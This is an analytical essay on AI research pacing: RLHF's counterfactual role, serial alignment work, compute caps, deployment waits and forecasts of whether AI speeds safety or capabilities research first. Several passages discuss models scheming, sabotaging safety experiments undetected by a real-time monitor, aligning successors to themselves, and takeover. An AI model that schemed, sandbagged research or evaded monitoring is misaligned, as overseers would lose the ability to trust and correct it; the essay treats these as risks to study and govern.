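How much RLHF contributed depends on whether another method would have worked as well. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it talked directly to users, was easy to access and surprised people who had not noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had tuned one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. In the side-by-side comparisons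 Christiano had seen, the successor was only modestly better. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. One suggested that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for preventing bad ones, which companies worry about before a release.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users, a possible test of whether a chatbot could be a viable product without RLHF. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought this showed that the next-best method did not produce a viable product. But another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, although neither of those was trained with RLHF. Bing also drew on web search, which users exploited to provoke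 it, so training may not fully explain the difference.

The two also disagreed about how soon someone else would have done it. Habryka thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, cared enough about safety that he would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. He expected the public to discover how capable language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on this view OpenAI only brought some investment forward by a few months. But OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so GPT-4 does not show what would have happened without the method.

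Habryka's larger figure is right only if supervised fine-tuning was too weak for a successful chatbot, other developers were well over a year away from RLHF, and investors needed a hit product to notice the technology. If any one of these is false, the effect shrinks toward Christiano's estimate. But the growth in chip sales since 2023 makes early excitement look more harmful than it did then, at least if ChatGPT started the boom.

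Christiano's defense also depends on RLHF having helped safety. One commenter argued that if others would have developed it anyway, his work made no difference to safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. The dates partly support him, since researchers were using RLHF on language models in 2019, three years before the public took notice. But they gained less from those years than he had hoped, because the methods he wanted to build on RLHF needed much larger models. Developing RLHF early probably did little to bring powerful AI forward or to help alignment.

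### Work that more people cannot hurry

RLHF had to wait for better models, but some safety research may simply need time. Soares distinguishes this serial work from parallel work, which many people can do at once, and thinks alignment needs a good deal of the serial kind. Studying a model's behavior is mostly parallel, because a hundred researchers can run a hundred experiments, while finding the right concepts for a theory is mostly serial. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed a researcher to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. He adds that some fields need a new generation that has grown up with the old concepts and can see past them.

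Soares gives an example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AI reaches the dangerous level in 26 years, these problems can be solved with a year to spare. If a line of research completes all 900 parallel person-years but also speeds up capabilities by two years, AI reaches that level in 24 years, a year before the four problems are solved. Soares says this trade would be fatal.

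Soares assumes that the two years are a permanent loss. If compute sets the pace, part of that head start may wash out.

| Outcome of the trade | AI reaches the dangerous level | Serial work finished in time? |
|---|---|---|
| No wash-out | Year 24 | No, one year short |
| Half wash-out | Year 25 | Only just |
| Full wash-out | Year 26 | Yes, with a year to spare |

If about half of a head start disappears, as Christiano guesses, the trade goes from fatal to barely survivable. People who accept Soares's numbers should still refuse the trade if they can, because nobody knows to within a year how long the serial work will take.

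The four serial problems in this example need only four people (or four small teams), but the work needs to start now. Serial work also seems the easiest safety work to move earlier by itself, since a theory of how minds pursue goals does not need a capable model and does not immediately improve one. Soares thinks such theoretical work is less likely than mainstream research to shorten the time to powerful AI, but might shorten it by more if it did. He therefore advises caution about publishing either kind of research.

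Theoretical work is also the hardest to check. A researcher could waste ten years on concepts for a kind of system that nobody builds, and Soares himself doubts that this kind of research will succeed. Christiano advises solving the problems that existing systems have and then moving on to the next. This approach wastes less effort on wrong guesses but leaves any problem that needs long serial work for later.

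Serial work would take less time if AI could do it. Greenblatt and Stastny consider AI that runs at perhaps 50 times human speed, which would do 25 years of serial thinking in six months. The AI would have to be good at the kind of thinking involved, and companies have little reason to train it for that.

### Teaching AI philosophy early

Developers can train a model well when they can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics. Much of alignment research is harder to check because it includes conceptual reasoning, which is work on questions that no experiment or proof can settle, such as what goals an AI should have or how much risk is acceptable.

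Greenblatt and Stastny expect that people will eventually have to leave most safety research and strategy to AI, and they want to use the weakest AI that can do the job. A weaker system is easier to check and less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing goals of its own. If companies neglect conceptual reasoning, they will have to build much more powerful systems to get one that is good enough at safety work. They therefore propose improving conceptual reasoning early, so that AI can take over safety research before more dangerous abilities appear.

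Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models on tasks that exercise judgment but have checkable outcomes, such as forecasting or playing games under great uncertainty. Developers could also pay people to produce examples, or test which kinds of training carry over to conceptual work. Greenblatt and Stastny advise against a general effort to make models more useful, because it would clearly speed up AI progress and companies are already doing it.

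Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, used to favor improving AI's philosophical ability but came to fear this was too hard. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) proposes making AI good at strategy instead. A competent and well-intentioned system might conclude that AI should not yet improve itself, and help people arrange a pause. Dai thinks strategy is easier to teach than philosophy because the goal is clearer and developers can build on simpler kinds of planning they already know how to train.

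Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the systems are not aligned, since better strategic ability would help them take over. One commenter doubted that better understanding would be enough, because plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but cannot get the world to agree. Another expected strategic ability to improve along with general ability anyway, so a special effort would add little.

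Later in 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued against these proposals on the grounds that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. Models reason poorly about concepts and are unreliable when there is no known right answer, and fixing this would speed up both kinds of research. Shorter timelines would then hurt the work that most needs time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their compute. The critic also argued that people would hand research to AI only if they trusted it, and thought that a lack of trust limited this more than a lack of skill. If so, working on alignment directly would help at least as much and carry less risk.

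The critic also argued that if conceptual reasoning overlaps with general ability, it is hard to believe two of the supporters' claims together. One is that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning. The other is that outsiders cannot speed up AI because companies have already found the easy improvements.

A researcher who works on such training replied in the comments that both can be true. For example, a speaker of Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving its debating in English, although the two skills overlap almost completely. The model already has the general ability and only needs to learn to apply it to a neglected subject. The researcher had seen something similar in two older Anthropic models, which sometimes wrote that 0 is greater than 1 when they reasoned about decision theory, but did not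 remember them making such wild mistakes in mathematics elsewhere. A few examples might be enough to teach such a model to use its arithmetic there.

The researcher thought current models were aligned well enough that ordinary capability gains made them more useful to alignment researchers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was much more helpful with experiments than Opus 4.1.

Another LessWrong user, williawa (2026), warned in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that better conceptual reasoning could also lead models to scheme. williawa argues that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that they don't scheme largely because they reason poorly about abstract questions. A model that thinks more clearly about its own goals may notice that they conflict with its developers' goals. Supporters of the training had called this risk "a much more important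 downside than the effect on timelines", but expected the training to help safety more than scheming, whereas williawa expects it to help scheming more.

The effect of better conceptual training depends largely on how companies respond to it. If a company trains ever larger models until one is good enough at conceptual work, the better training lets it stop at a smaller model, which is less able to scheme. If it instead trains the largest model it can by a fixed date, it gets a model of the same size as before, with better judgment but possibly more ability to deceive. Companies are more likely to work to a fixed date when compute sets the pace and they are racing to use it. The proposal therefore works best for a company willing to leave some of its compute unused.

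### How far narrow training spreads

The critic and the researcher disagree most about whether training on one kind of problem improves a model at others. The critic pointed to experiments in which training on logic puzzles improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and to step-by-step prompting, a simple method that helped with almost everything. If a method improved a model's philosophy, other people could use it for AI research.

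The researcher argued that training on a small dataset usually helps mainly with similar tasks. Capabilities researchers had often told the researcher that a proposed philosophy dataset was too far from what customers ask for to help much. Initial training improves a model at nearly everything, but it needs an enormous amount of varied text. The researcher regarded step-by-step reasoning and training models to follow instructions as exceptions, because their benefits carry over to many other tasks.

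Mechanize, which makes training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring), describes each one as about a week's work by one engineer to fix a single failure in a leading model. This fits the view that training on one task does not easily improve performance on others, since companies would otherwise not need to pay for fixes one at a time. But Mechanize profits from that belief, and many small fixes could add up to a general improvement.

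Neither side measured how much training on philosophy helps with AI research. There is some reason to expect it to help less than training on logic helps with mathematics, because a computer can check answers in both logic and mathematics. In philosophy, people or another AI have to grade the answers, which is less reliable. A better grader for philosophy would do little for mathematics, where developers already have a better way to check answers. It might do more for the parts of AI research that also lack quick answers, such as choosing which direction to pursue.

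If the researcher is right, the side effects of safety work are smallest in two situations. One is when companies are already working hard on the same ability, so a small outside effort adds almost nothing. The other is when the ability is too specialized to carry over to anything companies want.

The second situation can also be dangerous. The researcher worried less about speeding up AI in general than about abilities that companies are not trying to train but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in its safeguards. Because nobody else is working on these abilities, even a small project could make them arrive much earlier.

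The critic said that clear examples of a narrow improvement with no wider use would be persuasive. The researcher has suggested recording philosophers' discussions as training data. A developer could test whether they produce such an improvement by training a model on the recordings and comparing its scores before and after on philosophy, AI research and finding flaws in safeguards.

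## Will AI speed up safety research or capabilities research first?

AI companies now hand much of their research to AI, so the order of discoveries depends partly on which kind of research AI helps most. A shortage of compute could favor safety research. Suppose a capabilities researcher has fifty promising training methods and enough chips to try five a month. An AI assistant that thinks of fifty more does little for her. But a safety researcher trying to work out what it means for a model to have a goal needs hardly any chips, so a capable assistant could multiply what she gets done.

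Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for capabilities research that Greenblatt proposed:

pace of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI gives a company ten times as much research labor and the chips stay the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would take about 66 times the labor. If safety research depends more on labor, with a made-up exponent of 0.9, ten times the labor would make it about eight times as fast, and 13 times the labor would make it ten times as fast.

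AI workers also run on chips, so companies have to choose which research gets those chips. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, twice the share that went to safety, according to company estimates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A compute shortage can favor safety research only to the extent that companies assign AI to it.

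### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner spent about a week forecasting which research AI will speed up first, starting from two scenarios. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, and within a year AI improves as much as it did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and gives few clear signs of success, so it speeds up only in 2032, when it is already far behind. In the second, AI helps with many areas of safety research in 2030, and researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability. Capabilities research still depends mostly on building more compute, so the extra AI labor hardly affects it until 2032.

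In the second scenario, compute limits progress, and Wehner thinks this is much safer. To judge which scenario is more likely, he asked in what order areas of research would become ten times as fast, making ten years of progress at today's rate in one year. He picked ten arbitrarily and says any number from two to thirty would give about the same answer.

Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning easiest for AI to speed up. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area and gave his own scores. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs and took a weighted average, weighting his scores and the models' 5 to 3. He also gathered evidence for two of the factors, counting the papers on Google Scholar to see how much material AI could learn from and having a small Claude model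 rate ten papers from each area for how much insight they required.

He also chose the weights. The table lists them with the average scores for each group, and the last column shows how much each factor adds to capabilities research's lead in the final score.

| Factor | Weight | A high score means | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
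| Feedback quality | 2.5 | Researchers can easily tell success from failure | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Compute or labor | 2.5 | The work is short of labor more than of compute | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Insight or routine | 1.5 | The work is mostly engineering | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Task length | 1.0 | The work divides into short tasks | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | Companies want to automate it | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
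| Scheming | 0.4 | A misaligned AI has little reason to sabotage it | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Data | 0.2 | There are many papers and much code to learn from | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

Safety research scored 5.21 on average and capabilities research 6.45, so Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up first. The scores of individual areas overlap, though.

| Research area | Kind | Feedback | Compute or labor | Overall |
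|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act on its own) | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Making and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
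| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Better algorithms for pre-training | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people cannot easily judge) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Compute is the only factor on which safety research clearly does better than capabilities research. Alignment theory gets a perfect 10.00 because it needs very little compute, while pre-training gets 2.12, the lowest score of the ten areas. But progress in alignment theory is hard to judge, so it comes last overall, even though it is the area that AI labor could in principle help most.

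AI labor may help pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, less than any other capabilities area. Yet pre-training produced most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

### How much rests on the weights

The two heaviest factors in Wehner's forecast, feedback quality and compute, nearly cancel out, with feedback quality slightly stronger. Most of the remaining lead comes from smaller factors such as routine engineering, scheming and company incentives.

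The lead therefore depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If Wehner had given the compute factor a weight of 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two averages would be equal. Someone who believes that compute sets the pace of capabilities research could defend such a weight. But as Wehner points out, a faster researcher can also get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments or making training more efficient. That makes a compute shortage less of a barrier than his compute scores make it look.

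Better feedback would help safety research nearly as much. If its average feedback score rose to the level of capabilities research, its overall average would be 6.39, just below 6.45. Wehner therefore recommends giving more safety problems a numerical score that researchers can try to improve. Researchers could build small models with known faults and see which methods find them, or simulate contests between a team attacking a safeguard and a team defending it. He also suggests writing detailed research proposals now, so that AI needs less insight to carry them out, and building the software that AI workers will need to run safety experiments. Some of this software would probably speed up capabilities research as well.

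Wehner asks readers to take his conclusions lightly. He is unsure of the scores and weights, and he left out how well researchers can divide the work and what happens when they move between areas. An advance in AI might also speed up nearly every area at once, which would make the order matter less.

### Task length and scheming

A commenter thought Wehner had underrated safety research's advantage in task length. Future AI will do well on tasks that take hours and fail at tasks that take months. To improve such a system, capabilities researchers have to measure its ability, and if it already handles most week-long tasks, a test hard enough to be informative takes a long time to run. They would have to speed up the test or find a quicker substitute.

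The commenter made exceptions for two areas. Efficiency researchers try to make a model cheaper while keeping its ability fixed, so they do not need to measure that ability again. Pre-training researchers already have a good stand-in measure, which is how well the model predicts text. Safety researchers have never been able to use the long test. The natural test of whether an AI behaves well only until it can take over would be to give it enough power to take over. Nobody can run that test, so safety researchers have always used shorter ones.

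Wehner deferred to the commenter's experience, and the commenter decided that the point belonged under feedback quality. The point has since gained some support. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The objection narrows the gap in Wehner's forecast but doesn't close it. If feedback in the three affected areas (post-training, data and scaffolding) became as poor as it is in safety research, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83, still above the safety average of 5.21.

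The same commenter argued that a single score for scheming is misleading, because AI workers either will scheme or will not. If they don't, alignment research might speed up about as soon as capabilities research. Wehner agreed that a more sophisticated forecast would treat the two cases separately, and halved the scheming factor's weight to allow for his uncertainty. Capabilities research is still ahead without that factor, at 6.34 to 5.40.

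A weighted average may understate the effect of scheming, though. A scheming AI would have reason to do good capabilities research and subtly bad safety research, and people might believe the results. Anthropic monitors its AI workers in real time, and in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Such a monitor can stop a dangerous command, but it would be much less likely to catch an experiment that an AI had designed to find nothing.

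### AI-led research in late 2026

Wehner cited a forecast in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make AI research three times as fast by 2029, and professional forecasters gave an 8% chance. By late 2026 one company had already achieved a good part of that speedup.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to track how much of the company's research AI does. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and had Claude models rate how far AI had automated each kind. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means that Claude could do most of it from general instructions while people supervised. IT之家 adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone. Because Claude models did the rating,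 the percentages themselves are less reliable than the increase.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI development at Anthropic had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data, staffing and compute figures, and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for some 80% of the speedup. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

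METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next year, which counts against the idea that compute alone sets the pace. They were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, but this conclusion does not cover the compute used for experiments.

Tadepalli's objection concerns total research compute. When researchers get faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for them. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone makes progress 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, AI's share of the speedup drops below half. On this account, compute still sets much of the pace even when AI does much of a company's work, so Tadepalli favors rules that limit research compute.

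The speedup was also hard to see from outside at first. The think tank IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's later work covered one company and used unpublished data, so the two findings are compatible.

These results fit the capabilities half of Wehner's forecast, since the speedup appeared on tasks with clear answers. There is much less evidence for the safety half. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. AI can evidently speed up safety research when progress can be measured numerically. METR did not measure whether Anthropic's safety research as a whole had sped up, so nobody can yet say how far it lags behind capabilities research.

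### Giving safety research the new model first

Companies could also adopt a rule that safety research comes first. Wehner suggested that a developer use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic has a similar rule, a 14-day wait that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so safety researchers can presumably use the new model from the first day.

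*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with a longer version of the same rule, as part of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The passage, which Lifland quotes, suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could lengthen.

IFP reports that the length of software task a model can complete doubles roughly every seven months. If new models arrived in a steady stream at that pace, making capabilities researchers wait 14 days for each one would let safety researchers use AI that could handle tasks about 5% longer. The tasks would be 22% longer with a 60-day wait and 34% longer with a 90-day wait. In practice new models arrive in jumps, so the advantage would be larger just after a release and zero once the wait ended.

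Fourteen days is a very small advantage. The longer wait would do more to slow capabilities. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Who benefits from such a rule depends on its details. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule under which a developer would register a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed time, perhaps 10 days at first and later up to 90. Safety researchers who wanted to use the model as an assistant would have to wait with everyone else, so the rule would help find a model's faults before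 it did harm but would not speed up most safety research.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a much longer gap in August, with companies allowed to do AI research only with models that had finished training about nine months earlier. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months, those models would handle tasks less than half as long as the newest ones can. The gap also matters for scheming, because a model would be about nine months out of date before it had a chance to sabotage research or align its successor with itself.

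### Delaying the next model

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay moves dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days. That estimate is about timing, while the delay's effect on the order of discoveries depends on whether Anthropic learns something in those six weeks that it can use when it trains the model. A better alignment method that researchers find in December would have come too late for a run that started in November. If they find nothing, the delay achieves little, as with pauses in Gan's model.

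Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI will speed up safety research or capabilities research first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would change the balance between the two kinds of research for longer than six weeks.

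Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a rule that would settle the order directly. Developers would adopt common limits on capability, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks in using pretraining loss. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

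### Moving compute out of capabilities research

Another way to change the balance is to limit the compute that capabilities research may use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, have an outside auditor check the figures, and then move compute from capabilities research to other uses.

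| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities research by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, the smaller share reaches the old amount after about 12 and a half months. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes about 19 months. Capabilities research would stay that far behind its old schedule for as long as the cap lasted. This calculation assumes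 that only compute sets the pace, while AI Futures' estimate comes from a more elaborate model.

The authors think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China.

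A cap would also make the compute factor in Wehner's forecast more important. Capabilities researchers would have more untested ideas than ever and fewer chips to test them on, so AI labor would be worth less to them. In the example, safety research would have nearly three times its former share of compute, along with AI workers that capabilities research could no longer use. The cap would deliberately create conditions close to Wehner's second scenario.

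Caps on AI R&D compute work immediately, while waiting periods before deployment matter more as AI does more of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine them. Both need a way to check where the chips go. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company could get around almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This applies to waiting periods too, even though they do not mention compute.

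For auditing, companies would record every job on their chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what code or data. On the website for their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a public report about every two weeks, describing perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work. They think stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could in effect use 21%.

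### What counts as capabilities work

The hardest part of the plan is deciding which work to cap. Larsen and Dean would cap any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the AI labor that supports either. They admit they cannot give a crisp definition. They also worry that people inside a company would classify work in its favor without intending to deceive anyone.

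Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that cutting the work a definition covers has to slow AI substantially, even when companies relabel projects to avoid the cap, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these criteria, but Westover and Sheffield reject that definition because it would leave companies no compute for safety research, and because customer use, which would also be capped, spreads power and information about what the models can do.

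They accept that any narrower boundary will be fuzzy, so they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI. They also ignore work that uses very little compute.

The cap would affect some kinds of safety research much more than others. Alignment theory uses almost no compute, so the cap would hardly affect it. RLHF would probably fall under the cap because it made models into better products, and an effort to teach models better conceptual reasoning might too. These projects would then compete with capabilities research for the same 15%, inside companies with strong commercial reasons to favor capabilities. The rule would steer safety researchers toward work with little spillover, but it could leave too little compute for methods that help with both safety and capabilities.

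Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that does not depend on defining safety research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute, for example 25%, on work whose code and results they publish in full, with a few exceptions. About 70% would go to serving customers. Auditors would not have to judge whether the published work was safety research, because a company would have little reason to develop a valuable training method in that work if its competitors could read about it the same day. The drawback is that if a company develops one anyway, perhaps as a side effect of real safety work, every competitor gets it too.

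## Does it matter which developers get an idea first?

If companies had to publish part of their research, every competitor could use an idea as soon as one of them found it. Without such a rule, the company that finds an idea can publish it, test the models it builds with it, sell them at once or keep them for itself. Compute growth may determine when AI first reaches a dangerous level, but the company that gets there decides how carefully to test the model and who else can use it.

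Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made this kind of decision in October 2026 when it improved its Kimi model's coding and financial research but deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who gains when training becomes cheaper. They write a model's performance, *p*, as

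*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

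An improvement in compute efficiency has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because every developer who adopts it gets more performance from the same budget. Developers with the most compute were already ahead and also benefit, so they usually reach a new capability first. Smaller developers reach it after further improvements, when the largest have already gone past it.

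Suppose three developers, Large, Medium and Small, have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, and each one's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. One of them finds a better training method. A model's score is its developer's compute, multiplied by ten if the developer has the method. Models become dangerous at a score of 500, perhaps because they can break into well-defended networks on their own.

| Who has the method | Scores today (Large, Medium, Small) | Large reaches 500 | Medium reaches 500 | Small reaches 500 |
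|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 10, 1 | Month 21 | Month 51 | Month 81 |
| Large, in secret | 1,000, 10, 1 | Now | Month 51 | Month 81 |
| Large and Medium, after a leak | 1,000, 100, 1 | Now | Month 21 | Month 81 |
| Everyone, after publication | 1,000, 100, 10 | Now | Month 21 | Month 51 |
| Medium, in secret | 100, 100, 1 | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 81 |

If Large publishes the method, Medium scores 100, which only Large could do before, and Large scores 1,000, so Large is still ten times ahead. If Large keeps the method secret, it is a hundred times ahead of Medium and has 51 months before anyone else can build a dangerous model. A leak to Medium cuts that to 21 months. Publication helps Medium no more than a leak would, but it lets Small reach the dangerous score 30 months sooner.

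The bottom row shows why it matters who finds the method, even when the overall pace doesn't change. If Medium finds the method and keeps it to itself, the first dangerous model still arrives in month 21, as it would have if nobody had found it. But two developers now reach that point at the same time, so Large loses the 30 months it would have had alone.

Secrecy also has to outlast a rival's chip shortage to delay it. If Large's method leaks after a year, Medium still reaches 500 in month 21, because before then it has too few chips even with the method. A leak in month 30 would delay Medium by nine months. Between developers with equal compute, every month of secrecy delays the rival, because the rival could use the method at once.

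Releasing a trained model is a much bigger step than publishing a method. Small would need years to train a dangerous model even if it knew how, but if Large released its model's parameters, Small could run a model with a score of 1,000 the same day. Small could run fewer copies than Large because it has fewer chips, but nobody could take the model back.

### When the biggest developer is not first

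Pilz and colleagues first assumed that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from every improvement, and that nobody uses a model that someone else trained. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly favors the largest developers, which have increased their spending fastest, attract many of the best researchers, and keep more of their findings to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then better methods spread mainly when employees changed companies.

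When performance on a task has a limit, the leader's advantage shrinks as other developers approach it. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute soon stopped helping the leaders and everyone else caught up. If a dangerous ability has such a limit, the largest developer eventually loses its advantage in quality, though it can still run many more copies of its model.

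Some dangerous abilities may need little compute. AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system from 2020, used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, so the first developer to build a dangerous tool might be a small laboratory that nobody is monitoring.

### The lead as time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues value the leader's advantage mainly because it gives people time to prepare. In the example, Large could use the 21 months it has after publishing the method to test for the dangerous ability, warn governments, and have its own model find and fix software flaws before Medium's model can exploit them.

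A large developer gets no head start on a dangerous ability if it doesn't test for it. A developer that tests poorly may learn about the ability only after it has released the model, and attackers may learn at the same time. Some problems also favor the attacker however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. In such cases, governments could use the head start to control laboratory equipment or screen DNA orders.

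The lead helps least if the danger is that people lose control of the model, because Large can't safely use such a model for defense. Large could refuse to deploy it, but Medium's compute would keep growing until Medium could build one too. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability.

### How long the lead is in late 2026

Current leads are much shorter than those in the example. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

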